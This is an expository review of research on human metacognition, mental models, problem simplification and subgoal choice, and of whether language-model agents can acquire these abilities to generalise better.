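# Metacognition and mental models in human generalisation, and attempts to give language models the same abilities

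## What metacognition, mental models and generalisation are

Metacognition is observing how one's own thinking is going and steering it. A mental model is an internal representation of a situation's parts and relations, which a person can use to predict or infer things about it. Generalisation is performing well on cases that differ from those a person or machine learned from. Many researchers hold that people cope with unfamiliar problems because they are good at metacognition and at building mental models. Since about 2023, a growing number have asked whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have metacognition or could acquire it (Liu, Gani and colleagues, *Metacognition in LLMs*, 2026).

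Planning a trip involves all of these ideas. A traveller with three days in a city she has never seen looks at a map and notices that most of what interests her lies along the river. She splits the trip into smaller questions (where to sleep, what to see each day, how to get around) and settles them one at a time, which is decomposition. Then she puts the answers together, which is integration, and finds that her hotel is an hour from the concert on the last evening. She also notices that she has been comparing hotels all morning without getting closer to a choice, so she picks one and moves on.

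### Metacognition

The child psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s by analogy with "metalanguage", language for talking about language. In 1979 he defined it as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena". Proust (2025) recounts this history in the encyclopedia entry *Metacognition*. The definition covers lasting self-knowledge as well as momentary acts. The traveller may know that she always underestimates walking distances, know how to plan a route from a map, and know that a map is the wrong tool for finding out opening hours. All three are metacognitive knowledge, though none involves observing her own thinking.

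Flavell's definition leaves open how the watching and steering work. Most researchers use the scheme that Nelson and Narens (1990), two psychologists of memory, set out in *Metamemory*. It splits thinking into an object level, which deals with the problem itself, and a meta level, which deals with the object level. When someone is choosing a hotel, comparing two of them is object-level work, and deciding that the comparison has gone on long enough is meta-level work. The meta level holds a running model of what the object level is doing, but the object level has no model of the meta level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level. Control carries information down to the object level, and can start, continue or stop an activity there. Monitoring is needed as well as control because control doesn't return any information to the meta level.

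Monitoring and control can occur separately, so the distinction is useful for testing machines. A chatbot that prints "80% sure" but then behaves exactly as it would at 20% has, at best, monitoring without control. A program that rereads every answer three times, regardless of its quality, has control without monitoring.

Nelson and Narens illustrate the full loop with a student preparing for an exam. She sets a target level of mastery, studies an item, judges how well she now knows it, and compares that judgement with the target. If she falls short, she allots more time, chooses one of the strategies she knows, and repeats the process. Her judgement may be very inaccurate. In one experiment they report, students were told to study each item until they were certain they would recall it, but they recalled only 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope whose distortions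 an optician studies. They treat what people report about their own minds as data that needs explaining, which is useful even when inaccurate because people act on it.

Applied to reasoning rather than memory, metacognition goes by the name meta-reasoning: choosing a strategy, allotting effort, deciding when to stop.

Researchers disagree about what counts as metacognition. On one view, which Proust calls monist, a creature has metacognition only if it can form a judgement about its own uncertainty. Dualists, including Proust, think a feeling of uncertainty is enough, and point to 20-month-olds who turn to a parent for help when they cannot remember where a toy is. The word is used even more loosely in research on language models, where Liu and colleagues find no agreed definition and note that it often means only that a model reflects on its output and revises it. A reported gain "from metacognition"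 may therefore come only from this reflection and revision.

### Two things that go by the name "mental model"

The older sense of "mental model" comes from the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik proposed that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of the world in its head could try out actions in the model before risking them in reality. He described thought as three steps: translating events into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into events. An engineer can thus know that a bridge will bear a train without building it. The model has to share the structure of the real process only in the respects that matter at the time, so it need not look like that process. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations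 as the tide does.

Philip Johnson-Laird later built a theory of reasoning on a similar idea. According to *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024), people who hear a description construct a model whose layout mirrors the situation, and they accept a conclusion if it holds in every model that fits the description. Suppose the traveller reads that the museum is north of the station and the hotel is north of the museum. Only one north–south order fits, so she can infer, without being told, that the hotel is north of the station. If she reads instead that the museum and the market are both north of the station, two orders fit, and she cannot tell whether the museum or the market is further north. People are faster and more accurate when the premises yield a single model, which Johnson-Laird and Ragni count among the main evidence for the theory. A rival school explains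 everyday reasoning through probabilities.

*What are mental models?*, an introductory page by the theory's proponents, excludes network representations, "deep or shallow", on the ground that networks cannot represent negation or disjunction. This seems too quick a way to rule out language models, which deal with "not" and "or" all the time. The more useful test is whether a system has something inside it that it can use to predict and infer.

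The newer sense is used in computer science. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), from the University of Washington, uses "mental modeling" for the search for structure in a task, and then defines modelling as turning a sentence into an equivalent that a computer can run. For example, "the sum of 3 and 4" becomes `add(3,4)`. The traveller does much the same when she turns "see as much as possible on Tuesday" into a list of museums with opening hours and travel times, and a rule to choose the order that fits in the most visits before six.

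This activity is better called formalising a task, because it differs from having a picture of the city. She could know the city by heart and still set up the timetable badly, and a spreadsheet can solve the timetable with no picture of the city. So a system that writes good formal plans may still lack a mental model in Craik's sense.

### Four ways for a case to be new

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) classified more than 400 papers for *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. They describe good generalisation roughly as transferring knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. They found little agreement on which kinds of novelty matter. At least four kinds need to be distinguished.

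The mildest form of generalisation is to a new case of a known type, as when the traveller has ridden three of the city's tram lines and now takes a fourth. Machine-learning researchers test for this by shuffling a dataset and holding part of it back, so that the training and test cases come from the same distribution. Models often do very well on such tests and then fail elsewhere. Mathematical theories of learning also mostly cover only this case. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that no general guarantees exist once the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

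Combining known parts in a new way requires more generalisation. The traveller has learned the local words for "return", "child" and "ticket", and asks for a child's return ticket for the first time. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) discusses a well-known machine version, where a network is trained to follow simple commands, but not instructions that combine "jump" with other words, and is then tested on those. Standard neural networks failed this test, while people did well on a modified version. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives an even smaller example, in which a model trained on the string A P P L is tested on P A L P, which has the same letters in another order. A P P Y would be a harder test because it includes a letter that was not in the training string.

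Generalisation can also mean handling longer problems. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) defines this as training on sequences up to some maximum length and then predicting well on longer ones. Length can mean more text or more steps of reasoning. A plan for three weeks of unconnected day trips is longer than a plan for three days. If every booking depends on the one before, the chain of reasoning is longer too, and a planner might manage the first kind of three-week plan but not the second.

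The furthest kind of generalisation is to new domains. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to judge whether product reviews are favourable and is then given reviews of products that did not exist when it was trained. That is a small step compared with far transfer, in which someone uses what they learned in one field to do better in a very different one. For example, a person who has planned many trips might use that experience to schedule a laboratory's experiments well. The largest claims for metacognition concern far transfer, because advice such as "check your progress" applies anywhere.

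How new a case is depends on what the learner has already seen, which is often impossible to establish for language models. Their training text is enormous and, as Hupkes and colleagues complain, developers often do not release it. A puzzle that looks new to a researcher may have been in the training text, taken from a web forum.

### Language models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next fragment (pretraining). They then adjust the weights further by training it on particular tasks (fine-tuning), and often by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). After that the weights normally stay fixed, and users steer the model through the prompt, the text it receives. A prompt can include worked examples, called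 in-context examples, which guide the model without changing its weights. For instance, a user might paste in two old itineraries before asking for a new one.

Many language models write out their working before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace, as is a record of what a person says while thinking aloud. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 from people. Traces are convenient evidence, but several studies have found that models' written reasoning did not faithfully reflect how they reached their answers, so a trace is not a transcript of the underlying process.

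A language-model agent is a model running in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a search for trains; a program carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. If the search finds no Sunday service, the agent can try Saturday. The prompts and program that organise this are the scaffold, which some researchers call a "harness". A scaffold might only run the loop, or it might have one model act as manager and hand out subproblems to others. In the second design, the programmer has decided how to split up the task before knowing what it is. The programmer has done part of the meta-reasoning, so a good result is weak evidence that the model can do that reasoning itself.

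### The chain of claims

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* contains a compact version of the argument for building metacognition into machines, part of which it supports with a 2019 review by Thomas Griffiths and colleagues on meta-reasoning and meta-learning. Spelled out, the argument has four links:

1. People facing a hard problem find its structure, decompose it, monitor their progress and integrate the results.
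2. Doing this is what makes people generalise well.
3. Developers can give machines the same abilities.
4. Machines with these abilities will generalise better.

Observation can settle whether people have these habits, but it is much harder to establish that the habits cause people to generalise. Liu and colleagues state as fact that metacognitive flexibility makes reasoning robust to unseen problems, and they cite a strong correlation between metacognition and school performance. But good students differ from weak ones in many other ways. Ilievski and colleagues attribute people's success with little data mainly to common-sense expectations about physics and other people, which come from evolution and experience. Perhaps the traveller does well in a strange city because she has seen twenty others, and her careful planning adds little. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to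 compare people with equal knowledge who differ in how they monitor and plan, or test training that changes only monitoring and planning.

Whether machines can have the same abilities depends on what counts as the same. A model can write "let me check that" without the check affecting its answer.

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for expecting metacognition to improve generalisation in machines. They argue that a system with better metacognition would lower its confidence in novel situations, look for missing information, and reject implausible results before acting on them. They also concede that much of human metacognition exists to economise on scarce mental resources, and that a machine with abundant computing power might sensibly behave quite differently. A higher score does not prove better generalisation if someone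 tuned the system to the tasks in the test. The Washington researchers' agent beat rival scaffolds on most of their tests, but they say it cannot move to a new domain that needs substantially different decompositions until a person writes examples for it.

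## How people build a simplified model of a problem

The case for building metacognition into machines starts from the claim that people facing a hard problem first find its structure. Psychologists can't observe a person's representation of a problem directly, so they infer it from the mistakes people make, what they remember afterwards, where they look, and which problems they group together.

### Reasoning by constructing possibilities

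Johnson-Laird's theory holds that people reason by constructing situations in their minds, so an inference should get harder as more situations fit the premises. The main rival theory holds that people have a natural logic, and that they recognise the form of the premises and apply rules of inference step by step until they reach a conclusion. Lance Rips, Martin Braine and David O'Brien proposed theories of this kind, in which a problem is hard when the derivation is long or needs a rule that doesn't come readily to mind.

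The two accounts often predict the same difficulties. For example, three situations fit the statement "if the museum is free, it is crowded". The museum can be free and crowded, not free but crowded, or neither free nor crowded. *A New Look to a Classic Issue*, a study of reasoning and school achievement, says that people think about as few alternatives as possible because working memory (which holds information in mind during a task) is small. Many will start with only the free, crowded museum. If they then learn that the museum is not crowded, they may say that nothing follows, when it cannot be free. But a rule theorist can explain the same mistake, because the usual sets of rules have no single rule for this inference, so it takes several steps.

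Illusory inferences distinguish the accounts better. *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions* sets out the principle that mental models represent what is possible if an assertion is true and leave out what would make it false, which reduces the load on memory. People should therefore make predictable errors when an inference depends on what is false. Suppose that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the television, or Mark is standing at the window and looking into the garden. Suppose also that Jane is kneeling by the fire. When asked whether it follows that she is looking at the television, most participants said yes. It doesn't follow, because the statement about Mark may be true and the statement about Jane false, in which case she could be kneeling by the fire with her eyes shut.

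Johnson-Laird and Ragni take such illusions as evidence against formal rules, since any rule that produced them would contradict the rules for valid inferences. *Causal reasoning with mental models* adds that logic has trouble explaining which conclusions people draw, because infinitely many follow from any premises and most of them are silly. It also notes that a valid conclusion never has to be withdrawn, whereas people often withdraw conclusions when the facts turn out otherwise. This is good evidence against the idea that people reason by pure logic, but weaker evidence for Johnson-Laird's alternative, since Koralus and Mascarenhas have explained the illusion about Jane in another way. Ragni and Knauff think that people build one preferred model first, and that an inference's difficulty depends on how far this model is from the nearest counterexample. *Going Round in Circles*, a study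 of intuitive geometry, compares this proposal with the view that difficulty depends on the number of models, because the two rank the same inferences differently.

### What a simplification is worth

Most problems, unlike deduction puzzles, supply far too many facts, so the solver has to leave some out. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021, published in *Nature* in 2022), Ho, Abel and colleagues proposed a theory of what a sensible planner would leave out. They call the simplified representation a construal.

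In their theory a task consists of cause-and-effect relations, such as "if you walk into the sofa, you stop". A construal is a subset of these. The planner works out the best plan as if the subset were the whole truth, then carries it out in the real room, where the sofa still stops anyone who forgot about it. The value of a construal c is

V(c) = U(plan from c) − C(c)

where U is how well the plan does in reality and C is the number of relations the planner had to hold in mind.

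Here is an invented maze with seven obstacles. A person planning a route loses one point for every step and one for every obstacle they keep in mind. The shortest open route takes 14 steps, and two of the obstacles block shorter routes. A plan that never reaches the goal scores −100.

| Construal | What happens in the real maze | U | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven obstacles | Reaches the goal in 14 steps | −14 | 7 | −21 |
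| The two that block direct routes | Reaches the goal in 14 steps | −14 | 2 | −16 |
| None | Pushes against the first obstacle forever | −100 | 0 | −100 |

The construal with two obstacles scores best, although it is less accurate than the first. Adding a third obstacle would lower the score by a point without shortening the route. Even including an obstacle that saves half a step would lower the score, so the theory predicts that people will ignore some mildly useful information. It also predicts that they will notice certain obstacles far from the route they take, because those obstacles block the other routes.

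To make a prediction for each obstacle, Ho and colleagues gave every construal a probability that rises steeply with its value, then added up the probabilities of the construals that contain that obstacle. At the setting they fixed in advance, one extra point of value makes a construal about 22,000 times as likely, so the predictions are very close to those for a perfect simplifier.

### The maze experiments

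Ho and colleagues had online participants steer a blue dot to a goal on an 11-by-11 grid with a plus-shaped wall in the middle and seven obstacles around it. All the obstacles were in plain view, so participants had the chance to notice every one. After each of twelve mazes, 161 participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory identified as worth including in a simplified model of the maze. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the predicted probability of inclusion.

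In that version people could still see the obstacles as they moved. In a second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles vanished after the first step, so they had to plan in advance. The theory's predictions still held, including on trials that the experimenters stopped after two steps to ask for ratings. A third experiment, with 156 people, used mazes with obstacles that lay far from the best route but determined which route was best. Half the participants then saw two obstacles and had to say which had been in the maze. The theory predicted how often they were right and how confident they felt.

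People might remember an obstacle because it stands out visually or because they moved past it, so Ho and colleagues added control groups who did no planning. Some looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, but were only waiting for a red dot to appear. Others collected breadcrumbs along a path that a planner had taken. The theory still helped to predict the planners' answers after accounting for the controls' answers. Its coefficient fell only slightly for accuracy of recall, from 0.65 to 0.58, but fell from 0.18 to 0.05 for awareness. Awareness ratings seem to depend heavily on perception and movement, so the recall test is better evidence for construals.

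These measures were all taken after planning, so Ho and colleagues also tracked planning as it happened by hiding the obstacles until participants moved the mouse over them. Participants tended to uncover the obstacles that the theory predicted they would represent, and to keep the mouse on them longer. The researchers also tested ten other predictors, including distance from the start, predictions from an ordinary search through possible moves, and distance from bottlenecks that could serve as subgoals. When they put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time, removing the construal prediction worsened the model's fit the most or second-most on all nine measures.

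This is strong evidence that people take in roughly what is worth taking in, at least in mazes, but it doesn't show how they do it. The predictions come from planning with every possible subset of the obstacles, 128 subsets for seven obstacles, and comparing the results. Ho and colleagues state that they don't mean this as a description of the mental process.

### How people might find a good simplification

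It would be strange for people to choose a construal, or simplified model of a problem, by comparing the possible ones. To learn that an obstacle is safe to ignore, they would have to plan with the obstacle included, which takes more work than the simplification saves. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes less work. The planner starts with an almost empty picture and imagines moving towards the goal. At each step she looks a little way ahead, adds any object that is about to get in the way, and gradually forgets objects she hasn't needed for a while. She never compares the resulting construal with another one.

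Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data from all nine maze experiments in Ho's paper. On a test of memory for obstacles, the two models did almost equally well. The new model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.95 and the old model's at 0.93, and the two sets of predictions correlated with each other at 0.95. The new model did much better in the mouse-hovering experiments, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in one and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other. It also represented fewer objects on average, because it ignores obstacles on routes that the planner never considers.

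Ho's theory and Chen's account differ on how much metacognition simplifying a problem involves. In Ho's theory, picking a construal is a meta-level decision about how to represent the problem. In Chen's account, the simplified picture comes almost entirely from the object-level work of imagining the route, so a person who ends up with a good simplification may not have thought about her own thinking at all. However, Chen's account relies on two features of mazes: objects affect only what is close to them, and the whole scene stays in view. A traveller choosing a hotel can't discover by looking a little way ahead that the concert on the last evening of her trip is an hour away. Problems like hers still seem to need a more deliberate search for what matters.

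### Where attention departs from the theory

An obstacle's position also affects whether people notice it. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses Ho's first two experiments and reports a new laboratory experiment. In the new experiment, 35 people had six seconds to plan while keeping their eyes on the centre of the maze, with an eye tracker checking that they did.

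Ho's theory implies that an obstacle's neighbours matter only through their effect on the plan. In all three data sets, though, people who reported noticing an obstacle also tended to report noticing the two closest to it, and tended not to notice the furthest ones. This remained true after the researchers controlled for the theory's predictions. People also came closer to the ideal simplification when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right, which suggests that they can attend to one side of the visual field more easily than to scattered spots.

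The researchers then added a "spotlight" to the theory by averaging each obstacle's predicted probability with the mean for its neighbours within three squares. If a useless obstacle with a probability of 0.1 and a crucial one at 0.9 are each other's only neighbours, both end up at 0.5. This version fitted people's reports better in all three data sets. In the new experiment, the improvement came entirely from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides.

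The most awkward result for the original theory is that participants solved mazes faster on trials where their awareness departed further from its predictions. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided layouts may be responsible, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that people were both faster and closer to the theory on those layouts. Participants solved 95% of the mazes within 20 seconds and by close to the shortest route, which left little room for a better construal to improve performance. The maze studies are therefore much more informative about what people represent than about whether representing the right things makes them better at solving problems.

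There is less evidence from outside mazes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the theory to a road scene, where it predicts that a driver will attend only to the two cars on the road. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), 70 people chose how finely to observe a causal system that they were trying to control. They chose medium detail, which was enough for the task, in 43% of decisions, and chose it more often as they went along. They chose coarse observation, which used the fewest resources, in only 19% of decisions.

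### Recognising the form of a domain

A construal selects from parts that the solver already recognises, but in an unfamiliar domain people must also work out how the parts are arranged. For example, biologists arrange species in a tree, colours form a ring, and army ranks run from lowest to highest. Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum (2008) modelled how a learner could discover which arrangement applies, and Kemp's *The acquisition of inductive constraints* (2008) describes the model alongside experiments on people.

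The learner considers forms F (tree, ring, chain, order, separate groups and so on) and particular structures S of each form, such as one specific family tree of animals. Given data D, the learner scores each combination by Bayes' rule:

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

The first factor favours structures that fit the data, and the second favours simple structures within a form. The model recovered a tree from tables of animals' features, a chain from the votes of US Supreme Court judges, and an order from power struggles in a troop of monkeys. The structure it recovers can change with more data. With the equivalent of five features per animal, the model sorted the animals into separate groups. With 20 it produced a simple tree, and with 110 a more detailed one.

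Knowing the form lets people generalise very quickly. If a newcomer to the monkey troop defeats the top monkey, an observer who knows that the troop has a strict order can predict that the newcomer will defeat all the others. An observer who knows only who has beaten whom could not make this prediction.

Kemp tested whether people make this kind of inference. Twelve participants learned who sent red envelopes to whom in a company of four or five employees, then drew a plausible organisation for a six-person company in the same industry. For each of five simple forms, at least five of the twelve drew a larger company of the same form. When the first company had no recognisable form, no drawing appeared more than twice. In a second experiment, ten people learned a company's structure and then saw a new employee send one envelope. When the company was a strict order and the new employee sent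 the envelope to the person at the top, five of the ten concluded that she could send envelopes to everyone. A simpler strategy of assuming that a newcomer behaves like the one person she has dealt with explains the answers for some forms, but not for chains and hierarchies.

The samples were small and came from a single university, and the companies were simple and neatly structured. The experiments show that adults can recognise a form from one example and extend it. They can't show where the forms come from, because participants already knew about hierarchies and circles. The model has the same limitation, because it is given a list of forms from the start. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) replaced the list with a general preference for few connections, and their model still predicted how people extend properties from one thing to another. So people may behave as if they were choosing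 between a tree and a ring without ever thinking of either form.

### What experts see in a problem

People who know a field well also represent its problems differently from novices. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a term of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without pencil or paper. Both groups made about the same number of piles. The undergraduates grouped problems by features such as "blocks on inclined planes" or "rotational things", while the doctoral students grouped problems that the same law would solve, such as conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common. The doctoral students took 45 seconds per problem and the undergraduates took 30.

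In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 physics problems that varied the objects and the physical laws independently, so two problems could describe the same set-up and differ only in the question. A novice sorted the problems almost entirely by objects, and a physics professor almost entirely by laws. A fourth-year student used both, separating force problems with springs from force problems with pulleys.

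Experts and novices differ more in what they infer from a problem's words than in which words they notice. When experts and novices circled the words that made a problem hard, the experts' choices were nearly always a subset of the novices'. But the experts talked about features that no problem stated outright, such as a "before and after situation", and used them to choose a principle. One expert had typically formed a first guess at the principle after reading a fifth of the problem.

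Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, credits Chi's study with establishing this contrast and prompting a long series of card-sorting experiments. The contrast is less clear in larger groups. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each and found a large overlap between the better sorters and graduate students, which suggests that some beginners do see the principles.

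Card sorting also can't show whether seeing the principle makes someone a better solver, because the experts had years more physics experience as well as better categories. One result from Chi and colleagues suggests that seeing the principle and solving the problem are closely tied. When asked to describe their "basic approach" to each problem, the experts named a law. The two novices, both with an A in mechanics, either went straight to the equations or gave a plan that would suit any problem, which was to work out what is happening, see how the things relate and find formulas that connect them.

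## How people choose subgoals and combine partial results

Someone with a good simplified picture of a problem still has to search for a solution, and the search can be enormous. Suppose the traveller wants to cross a country by rail in eight stages, and every station offers three lines. She has 3^8 = 6,561 routes to consider. If she knows a town exactly halfway along a good route, she can split the journey there and search 3^4 = 81 routes to the town and another 81 onwards, for a total of 162.

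The saving grows with the length of the problem. With b options at each of d steps there are b^d paths, and a good midpoint leaves 2 × b^(d/2). A 16-stage journey on the same network has about 43 million routes, but only 13,122 with a midpoint. A badly placed subgoal saves much less, or adds work:

| Subgoal on the eight-stage journey | Routes to search | Stages travelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,561 | 8 |
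| A town halfway along a good route | 81 + 81 = 162 | 8 |
| The next station on a good route | 3 + 2,187 = 2,190 | 8 |
| A town eight stages from both the start and the destination | 6,561 + 6,561 = 13,122 | 16 |

Even a poor guesser should look for a midpoint here. She could try 40 towns, search 162 routes for each, and still consider fewer routes than she would with no subgoal. But she has to notice when a town is a poor midpoint and drop it, which requires monitoring.

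### Means-ends analysis

The idea that a solver can generate subgoals by a general method goes back to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created in 1957 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Newell and Simon (1958) wrote it up in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. An earlier program by the same group, the Logic Theorist, worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove and took up the resulting subproblems in the order in which they arose. The General Problem Solver chose its subgoals by a method called means-ends analysis:

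1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick out a difference.
2. Find an action that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the action is possible, take it and compare again. If it isn't, make it a subgoal to bring about the conditions that the action needs, and apply the whole method to that subgoal.

Suppose the traveller is at her hotel and the concert is in a village 30 kilometres away. The difference between her current situation and her goal is distance, which a bus can reduce. The bus requires a ticket, the ticket machine takes only coins, and she has none, so she first buys a coffee with a banknote to get change. Buying coffee has no obvious connection to the concert, but she arrives at it because each subgoal leads to the next. Some recent language-model agents work similarly, calling themselves on parts of a task.

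Newell and Simon compared the program's steps with transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solved logic problems. They intended the program as a theory of human thought as well as a piece of engineering. Anderson (1993, *Problem Solving and Learning*) accepted means-ends analysis as a general description of how human cognition is organised. But he argued that it needed an account of practice, because it doesn't explain why people vary from one attempt to the next or improve.

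The program also needed a table linking each kind of difference to the actions that reduce it, and someone had to write one for each new domain. A solver who always reduces the difference will overlook solutions that first increase it. If the fast train to the village leaves from a town in the opposite direction, someone who only tries to get closer won't consider going there.

### What makes a subgoal worth having

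Means-ends analysis produces subgoals one at a time, in the middle of solving a problem. It doesn't identify which places on a map would make useful stopping points in general. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) applies the reasoning behind construals to subgoals, proposing that a good decomposition keeps plans short and reduces the computation needed to find them. This theory, called resource-rational task decomposition, has three layers, each nested inside the next.

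The innermost layer plans the individual actions that lead from a place s to a subgoal z. A search procedure produces a plan π after running for a time t. The reward is the quality of the plan, which is better the fewer places it passes through, minus the search time. Since the procedure may involve chance, the theory averages over what it might produce:

R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) × [−|π| − t]

The middle layer chains subgoals together to reach the goal g. From each place, the planner picks whichever subgoal in the available set Z gives the best total, counting the reward for reaching it and the value of continuing from there:

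V_g(s) = max over z { R(s, z) + V_g(z) }, with V_g(g) = 0

The goal itself is always among the options, so the planner can also go straight there.

The outer layer scores the whole set of subgoals by averaging over the journeys a person might have to make, weighting each by its probability p:

V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) × V_g(s)

Correa and colleagues illustrate the theory with someone walking from work to the post office, who might first head for a familiar café. To use invented numbers, suppose the direct route has 6 steps and takes 60 units of search, for a value of −66. Getting to the café takes 3 steps and 10 units of search (−13), and going on to the post office takes 4 steps and 12 units (−16), for a total of −29. The café route is one step longer but has a much higher value because it takes less search. Suppose also that half of her journeys are to the post office and half are to a gym next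 door to work, which has a value of −4 whether or not she knows about the café. The café then raises her average value from −35 to −16.5. A subgoal that helped only on a journey she makes once a year would barely raise the average.

The formulas leave out the effort of choosing among subgoals, so adding a subgoal to the set can never lower the set's value. A person with fifty possible subgoals would have to spend some effort deciding between them. The researchers avoided this problem by scoring each possible subgoal as if it were the only one.

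### Why the search procedure matters

The best subgoal depends on how the planner searches. Correa and colleagues tried several search procedures, including breadth-first search and iterative deepening. Breadth-first search examines everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on, and it has to remember every place it has visited. Iterative deepening explores paths up to one step long, then starts again with paths up to two steps long, and so on until it reaches the goal. It repeats a lot of work but only has to remember its current path. Both ran faster on a simple grid when given the midpoint as a subgoal.

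A subgoal slowed down the random walk, a procedure that moves to a neighbouring place at random until it reaches the goal. On a square with corners A, B, C and D, for example, a random walker going from A to the opposite corner C needs 4 moves on average. B is halfway along a shortest route, but a walker who must visit B first needs 3 moves on average to reach B and 3 more to reach C, or 6 altogether, because she would often have reached C through D without visiting B. A nearer target helps a planner who looks ahead, because the planner can stop looking sooner, but a random walker doesn't look ahead. A subgoal never speeds her up, and it slows her down unless every route to the goal passes through it.

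### Which subgoals people choose

Earlier experiments had mostly used maps with an obvious bottleneck, such as two clusters of places joined by one link. Nearly every theory predicts that people will choose the bottleneck as a subgoal, so results from these maps can't show which theory is right. Correa and colleagues began with all 11,117 possible connected maps of eight places. They kept the 1,676 with at least ten journeys of three or more moves, and drew 30 of those at random.

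The analysis covers the 806 people who had learned to travel efficiently, out of the 952 who finished the experiment. Each person saw eight icons arranged in a circle in random order, so distance on the screen didn't show how the places were linked. They made 60 journeys while seeing only the links from their current position. Half of the journeys were single moves, which the researchers added to even out how often people visited each place. Otherwise, the best subgoals under the theory would also have been the most familiar places.

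Participants then named a place they would visit on the way for each of ten journeys. For the same journeys, they next said what they would set as a subgoal. Finally, they chose one place for instant teleportation. The scores below measure how much better each account predicted their answers than random guessing.

| Account of how people choose | Visit on the way | Set as a subgoal | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
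| Betweenness centrality | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Correa's theory, iterative deepening | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Correa's theory, breadth-first search | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
| Compressing the best routes (Solway, 2014) | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Inferring clusters in the map (Tomov, 2020) | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |
| Places visited most often | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
| Correa's theory, random walk | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |

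With iterative deepening, the theory beat both rival accounts of what an ideal decomposer would do, but a simple heuristic, betweenness centrality, beat the theory. Betweenness centrality measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. In a row of five towns, for example, the middle town lies partway along four of the ten possible journeys, each of its neighbours along three, and the end towns along none. Across all 11,117 maps, this measure and the iterative-deepening version of the theory favoured similar subgoals, so people may be using centrality as a shortcut to a nearly ideal decomposition.

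Centrality is an odd shortcut, though, because calculating it exactly means finding the shortest routes between every pair of places, which is more work than planning any single journey. People could estimate it by remembering which places they had visited most often, but the single-move journeys weakened the link between visits and centrality, and the number of visits predicted people's answers less well than centrality did.

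The subgoals people named were less closely linked to their routes than the table might suggest. People who named subgoals more often took shorter routes, but the correlation was modest (−0.29), and better knowledge of the map might explain both. When several routes were equally short, the one people had chosen passed through the subgoal they later named 75% of the time, compared with 71% for a random choice among those routes. The instructions had also recommended setting subgoals. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which subgoals people pick when they want one, but provides little evidence about how often they break a problem down without prompting.

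*Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* cites an experiment in which people choosing between two equally long paths preferred the one that crossed fewer boundaries between regions. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people problems that required planning one to eight subgoals ahead, and found that they tended to plan only as far ahead as each problem required.

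### Similar preferences in neural networks

People might prefer central places without working out which places are central. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) trained neural networks to produce shortest routes on the 30 maps from Correa's experiment and on 50 larger ones with 15 places. Most of the networks were small transformers, the type that language models use. When a journey had several shortest routes, they picked one at random for training, so the examples for that journey did not favour any of them.

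The networks still came to prefer routes through places with high betweenness centrality on journeys they had not seen in training. This happened because central places appear in the answers to many different journeys, so a network that learns all the journeys together develops a general preference for those places. Adding single-move journeys, as in the human experiment, didn't remove the preference. It also appeared on entirely new maps when the researchers listed a map's links in the input, although the better type of network then solved only a little over 60% of the longer journeys. Networks that learned from random walks, or from walks visiting every place exactly once, developed no such preference, so the networks needed practice at travelling efficiently as well as experience of a map.

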